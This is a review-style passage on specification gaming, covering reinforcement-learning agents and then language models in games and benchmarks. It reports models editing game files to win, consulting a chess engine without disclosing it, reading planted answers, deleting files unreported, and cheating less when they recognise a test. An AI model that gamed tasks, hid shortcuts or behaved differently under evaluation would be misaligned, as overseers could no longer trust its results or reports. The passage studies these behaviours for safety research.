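| The same, but serving a busy stop is a second goal, and the tram can make up time by shortening its next stop. | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Sped without being late | All three |

The reward-maximising policy was correct in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When a method rated two paths as equally good, Alcaraz recorded the one he considered worse, so none of the correct results came from a lucky tie-break.

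These are graphs with a handful of states, where each action always has the same result, so they are far simpler than full games. Alcaraz also built them by combining the factors in his definition, such as whether the agent caused the exception and whether it had a compliant alternative. Lex-O's perfect result shows that it works as he intended in these situations, but not that it would recognise norm avoidance in a game nobody had analysed this way.

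The reward-maximising policy is also a weak comparison, because it broke the norm outright in three of its five failures and exploited an exception only in the other two, the second car case and the first tram case. A better comparison would be an agent that avoids violations first and then maximises reward, since such an agent has the most to gain from finding exceptions.

Some of the answers are debatable too. Alcaraz thinks that a home that runs short of energy because it was generous should be free to buy more, but he notes that anyone who disagrees could use Lex-C, which would then be correct in every case.

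### Strict priorities in a larger game

Strict priorities can cause trouble when the results of actions are uncertain. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. Alcaraz's methods could have the same problem, because they rank reward last. He suggests a tolerance margin for games with chance events, but an agent can use up the margin to increase its reward, as his taxi did when it cut across the pavement.

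Neufeld and colleagues tested a less strict ordering in a Pac-Man game with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. They trained agents with many combinations of penalties, then rated each agent by its score and its compliance with each norm. More important norms had larger weights, but a big improvement on a minor norm could outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

In one set of norms, the top norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Otherwise, he could eat only blue ghosts. As the researchers moved the weights closer to a strict ordering, compliance with the top norm improved only marginally, while violations of the ban on eating other ghosts rose significantly. This result supports their objection to strict priorities. The experiment does not test norm avoidance, because the permission to eat blue ghosts always applied and Pac-Man did not have to do anything to create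 it.

Another of their results might involve norm avoidance. When the researchers removed the permission, the two norms conflicted because Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points but was forbidden to eat any. Agents trained with DQN missed the deadline in about 41 per cent of games and ate a forbidden ghost about 0.09 times per game. They therefore broke neither norm in about half the games, which was possible only if Pac-Man ate no ghost and never reached 100 points. They won 18 per cent of games, compared with 84 per cent for DQN agents trained without norms.

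Neufeld and colleagues say that DQN has difficulty with this combination of norms, and early deaths may explain many of these games. But Pac-Man could also escape both norms by keeping its score below 100, so that the deadline never came. The averages do not show how often this happened. A designer who counted only violations would miss it, because a game in which Pac-Man waits below 100 points counts as fully compliant.

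### AlphaStar and the limit on its speed

A well-known dispute over the letter and purpose of a restriction concerned AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In this game, players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Programs can issue commands much faster than people, so DeepMind limited AlphaStar's average rate of actions. In the matches it announced in January 2019, the limits were:

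| Period | Average allowed per minute | Total allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

DeepMind based these numbers on human play, and the system ignored any actions above the limit. AlphaStar won its first five matches against MaNa, a professional player.

Critics objected that the limits on AlphaStar's average action rate allowed short bursts of superhuman speed. AlphaStar could have used all 50 actions allowed in a five-second period within one second, a rate of 3,000 per minute. The limits also counted all actions equally, although a precise command in battle is harder for a person and more useful than pressing the same key repeatedly.

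*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined recordings of the matches. In the second game, AlphaStar seemed slower than MaNa, averaging 180 actions per minute to his 270. Its fastest five seconds were also slower, at 495 actions per minute compared with 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which probably achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle and seemed to save much of its allowance of actions for these moments.

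Korzekwa also measured bursts of activity in matches between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds in combat, without any wasted actions. He concludes that its speed probably influenced the result substantially, though he thinks this is harder to establish than many critics assumed.

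The recordings do not prove that AlphaStar learned to exploit the limit. Saving actions for a battle is also sensible play, and AlphaStar had learned partly by imitating people. The limit still failed to give both sides similar speed in battles, when speed mattered most. The designers had used actions per minute as a proxy for human ability, but the counts for human players included many actions that did nothing useful.

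DeepMind later changed the limit to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, or 264 per minute, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This is less than half the earlier five-second allowance, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the new count excludes duplicates. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map, as people do. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* also describes the new restrictions as tighter than those in January.

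Under these conditions, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, so it could play extremely well without the earlier bursts. In a simplified version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues also tried looser and tighter limits. Tighter limits made the agents much weaker, but looser ones also made them weaker. The researchers suggest that agents allowed more actions may have spent their training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

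The new rule still limits an average, so as worded it would let AlphaStar use all 22 actions in about a second and then wait four seconds. A professional player approved the conditions, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted idea of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. Without one, nobody can show that the revised limit fully achieves its purpose.

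### Can better rules close the gaps?

One reply to all these cases is that the rules were badly written and the designer should write better ones. The boat race supports this. The table shows the best policy under five versions of the rule, with the checkpoint two steps from the start:

| Rule | Best policy | Value | Does the boat finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Loop for ever | 35.8 | No |
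| No second hit before the next checkpoint | Loop once, then shuttle for ever | 24.4 | No |
| The same, but crossing the checkpoint counts only the first time | Hit the target twice, then finish | 16.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| One hit per race | Hit the target once, then finish | 15.1 | Yes, at step 48 |
| No hits | Finish at once | 13.4 | Yes, at step 40 |

Adding a few words to the third rule is enough to make the boat finish. Researchers have made similar repairs. When agents with restraining bolts stalled to collect rewards for compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the incentive by penalising violations instead. DeepMind's revised limit left AlphaStar much less room for bursts of rapid actions, and the program still played at a very high level.

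The counterargument is that nobody can list every gap in advance. The restraining bolts and AlphaStar's limit both needed repairs after people saw them in use. Repairs can also create new gaps, as the first extra reward in Skiing did. A learning agent also tries far more strategies than a designer can imagine and keeps whichever score best.

Stricter rules can also prevent good behaviour. Alcaraz points out that a law against adopting a dog for the sake of a walk would probably stop genuine dog lovers too. In Pac-Man, keeping the player from the power pellets protected the ghosts but made the player lose most of its games. The boat race is unusually easy to fix because its designer knows every route and what each is worth.

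Alcaraz's ordering is a partial solution, because it discourages a whole class of exploits without requiring the designer to foresee each one. The agent should avoid relying on any exception it caused. But this works only if the loophole is an exception and the program can detect when it applies. The checkpoint rule has no exception, but the designer could reword it as "never hit the target twice, unless you have crossed a checkpoint since the last hit". The boat would then cause the exception whenever it crossed a checkpoint, and Lex would make it loop once and finish. AlphaStar's limit is harder to reword this way, because saving actions for a battle does not depend on an exception.

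Alcaraz says no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance won't occur, even for exceptions. His methods also handle only one agent at a time, so two agents could each create the exception the other needs.

Repairing rules one at a time is reasonable in a video game, where designers can easily train an agent, watch what it does and try again. The shuttling boat would obey every rule however long they watched it, so they also need to check whether it finishes. The objection that nobody can foresee every gap is much stronger when the first exploit could do serious harm, because the repair would come too late.

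## Do rules hold when the player is a language model?

The boat in the invented race received only a score and a list of moves, so its designer could not tell it what the checkpoint rule was for. A designer can give a language model the rule in writing, along with the reason for it and a description of the play that would defeat it.

A language model playing a game has usually had no training on the game's score, so its behavior comes from earlier training on text and other tasks. It has to interpret an objective written in ordinary language. It may also be able to do more than make legal moves. A network trained on an Atari game can only press the buttons, but a language model that plays through a command line can open files, write programs and run any other software it finds.

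### The boat race as a text game

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four models on text versions of the grid games from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, including the small boat race. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the aim. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

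The paper presents GPT-5-mini's loop as reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points of visible reward, compared with 24.07 for the model that raced. The loop is closer to poor play than to specification gaming, which requires a high score.

The researchers also told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score, which measures progress around the track, rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told the goal. The paper concludes that stating the task does not by itself remove the failure. But stepping back and forth can earn a visible reward of more than 20, and the model earned only 6.82, so most of the remaining shortfall again looks like poor play.

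The gaming was clearer when the researchers trained smaller models on the score. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth, which earned about 22 points of visible reward and almost no hidden score. The training method compared several attempts at the same game and reinforced the better ones. The models found this trick immediately and never completed a lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

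In another game, a short cut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. The researchers added an instruction to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but still settled on the short cut. Training overrode the instruction, although the instruction was advice and not a prohibition.

### Habits from other training

A model that has never trained on a game can still bring to it habits from training on other scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. They tested the models in eight settings outside games, such as recording sales to meet a quota that the valid sales could not reach.

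In all four pairs, the trained model gamed its task 32 to 170 per cent more often than the untrained one. The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which suggests that gaming is most common in tasks that resemble the training. The models also differed in ability, and some of the untrained ones made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to game them.

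### A lost position in tic-tac-toe

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a game of tic-tac-toe to three models. The model played X and had to move when O was one square from completing either diagonal. X could block only one, so it would lose to a competent opponent. The description listed the available actions, including making a move, quitting and changing the game's files. The game existed only as this description, and the model gave a single answer.

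Malmqvist varied the instruction that came before the description. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model chose to change the files:

| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| You are evil, and aim to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
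| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With no instruction, every answer was a legal move. The request for creativity had the largest effect, averaging 74.7 per cent across the three models (the paper's abstract gives 77.3, which does not match its table). Under the last instruction, the models quit in 51 to 66 per cent of answers. Malmqvist suggests quitting could be another form of specification gaming, but it is also arguably the most faithful way to follow the instruction, since every move in that position loses.

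The experiment shows that wording can greatly increase a model's willingness to break a game. It gives little evidence about whether a rule would have prevented this, because no instruction prohibited changing the files and the description offered it as an option. The models might also have acted differently in a real game. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, used a working chess environment and found that reasoning models often tampered with the game when told to beat a chess engine, while older kinds of model did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

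### Chess with an engine within reach

In 2026 Dean Valentine began a series of chess tests in which the model could take a shortcut by getting help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played White against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The prompt described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and said that only a win would score. The model could also get moves from Stockfish through its own workspace, and the prompt did not forbid this.

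Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the test in November. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message. Hoang then changed the description of what the test measured, without prohibiting the engine:

| What the test measures | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
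| "Your own ability", with a paragraph defining it | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Short definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Short definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Short definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Short definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning" reduced Astra's score almost to zero, and it lost nine of those ten games. Because following the rule hurt the player, the test is more informative than most experiments on restrictions, in which following the rule also helped. The samples are small, though. A wording that failed in a quarter of games would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten.

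A more general appeal may also work. In September, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* reported a pilot by a small consultancy, which preceded the same task with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines. Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games without the agreement and in none of the 10 games with it, all of which it lost. If the agreement made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that all three cases occurred in the games without it.

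The pilot's rate without the agreement, 3 in 10, was also far below Hoang's 20 in 20 for essentially the same task. The two used different software to run the model, and Hoang set it to reason at greater length. Either difference could have changed how often Astra used the engine, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

### Cheating or a fair reading?

Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could reasonably take "your ability" to include whatever tools it found. On this view, Astra failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly breaking one. The results support him, because if Astra had understood the rule all along and been willing to break it to win, one or two words should not have made it accept defeat.

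Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player chooses its own moves. Anyone who considers the prompt's purpose can see that if Stockfish picks the moves for both sides, the result doesn't measure Astra's ability. A model that has read a great deal about chess has presumably learned that players may not normally consult an engine during a game.

Brendan Long replied to Hoang by comparing the model to a genie that grants the intended wish only if it is worded with extreme precision. An experimenter can try different phrasings to see which one works, but someone who wants to use the model safely has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant and not something they forgot to forbid.

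Hoang ran 173 games to prevent one exploit that he already knew about, testing 41 variants three times each and then the best five ten times each. Among those five, "your own knowledge" did worse than "your own reasoning", though with so few games that could be chance. A designer probably could not have predicted which phrase would do best.

The word "cheating" exaggerates the disagreement. Hoang has a good case that Astra did not knowingly defy a rule. But specification gaming depends on what the designer intended, regardless of what the player understood, and by that standard Astra gamed the test in all 20 games. Long's point matters more to a designer who has to rely on the result.

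Ambiguity also can't explain every case. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be ambiguous, but note that in most of their settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming. The intended behaviour was therefore clear enough for some models to find.

### What explicit prohibitions achieve

Hoang deliberately did not prohibit the engine. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested prohibitions directly in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the player files to browse in TextArena, a collection of text games, and planted shortcuts in those files, such as the answer to a puzzle or a bug in the game's code. Because the researchers knew where each shortcut was, a program could detect its use without anyone judging the model's motives.

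Five models played Wordle (guessing a five-letter word), Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle under three kinds of prompt: the rules of the game alone, an instruction to follow the rules strictly, and an explicit ban on hacking and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less with each stricter prompt, but some hacking remained even under the ban. Each model played only 30 games under each kind of prompt, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

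Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when told this. That differs from Malmqvist's results, though his strongest instructions also asked for creativity or for winning at any cost. Difficulty mattered more, and most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder. A rule that seems to work in easy games may therefore fail in hard ones.

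A model can also discover a shortcut during play. When five models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, three eventually looked up the hidden answer, often after several games without doing so. A model that had looked it up once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues take this repetition as evidence that the behaviour was deliberate, although they accept that a model might first open a file out of curiosity.

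They also ran a larger comparison of 12 models on 21 games. The prompts told the player to follow the game's rules but did not say how it could use the files. The models' average hacking rates ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. Good behaviour with one kind of short cut did not predict good behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4-mini never looked up a hidden answer or read its opponent's instructions, but it exploited planted bugs in 40 per cent of runs. Some of those cases may have been accidents, since a player can trigger a bug without understanding it.

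Prohibitions had a similar effect outside games. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade the specific exploit in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed its tasks before. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the coding tasks. The researchers expect prohibitions to work less well in ordinary use, because designers cannot forbid a specific exploit they don't know about.

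They also tried giving the models a permitted way out of an impossible task. In a data-entry job where one task had no description, they told the models to skip any task the models could not do. The rate of invented answers fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. The same approach worked less well in coding, where it did not help some models at all.

### Measurements from late 2026

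Published cheating rates now differ widely between models. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

In December, Gray Swan published more encouraging figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers ordinary office and programming tasks rather than games. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

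Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in the chess tests, and in 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. It found rates of 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two of Google's newest models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, also gives rates of 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

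There is some reason to doubt that the lower cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models mean the end of reward hacking, a possibility raised in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar story of 6 December. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a task on which Fable 5.2 often took a forbidden short cut. Adding one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents, cut the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

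The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low rate in a test may be partly because the model recognizes that it is being tested. A written rule could then seem to work better in an evaluation than it would in ordinary use.

Measured cheating rates also depend on the tasks. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, whereas Gray Swan found the same low rate for both models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that required tools and found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent.

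### Code that rejects illegal moves

Some rules need no interpretation, because a program can check them. In a chess competition between language models, 78 per cent of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. Programmers often prevent this with a harness, which is code that connects the model to the game and can check what it does. Writing one for each game takes a lot of work, so Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own:

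1. The model writes two functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal.
2. The researchers run the code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping when it crashes or makes an illegal move.
3. The model receives up to five of the failures, with the game's error messages, and revises the code. If the checker approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, it revises only the function that proposed it.
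4. The cycle repeats until every move is legal or the time runs out. A search procedure keeps several versions of the code and mostly refines the ones with the highest share of legal moves.

During play, the language model chooses a move and the checker examines it. If the checker rejects it, the model receives a warning and tries again. The harness resembles a shield that corrects the player's chosen move, but it checks only whether the current move is legal, and there is no proof that its code is correct.

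Lou and colleagues built harnesses for 145 games in TextArena, and every move in their later test runs was legal. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness won 56.3 per cent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 per cent. In 16 one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745.

But as in the first shield experiments, the player had no reason to resist the restriction, because an illegal move gains nothing in these games.

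### Legal moves that defeat the purpose

A harness of this kind would have made no difference to Hoang's chess games, because Stockfish recommends legal moves and Astra entered them in the normal way. The designer cared about who had chosen the move, but the checker is given only the move and the position. In the invented boat race, every step of the loop is also legal, so a boat with a perfect harness could still circle for ever.

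A learned checker can even approve moves that the written rules forbid, because it learns what is legal from the game program, which may have a bug. In one of the short cuts that Roth and colleagues planted, the sliding-tile puzzle accepted a swap between any two neighbouring tiles, although the rules only allow sliding a tile into the empty space. A harness trained on that program's error messages would learn that swaps are allowed, whereas a person writing the checker from the rulebook would have excluded them.

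Code can enforce part of the designer's intention if it controls the model's tools as well as its moves. The designer of the chess test could have kept the engine on a separate machine that accepted only moves from the game. The program that detected when a model opened the hidden answer in Wordle could have blocked access instead. These controls don't depend on how the model interprets a prompt, but somebody has to identify each shortcut first, so the written instruction still has to cover the ones nobody has noticed.

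Lou and colleagues also had the model write programs that played one-player games on their own. These programs averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, and cost almost nothing to run. The search scored a program 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise scored it higher the more reward it earned. In the boat race, this scoring would rank a program that loops above one that finishes.
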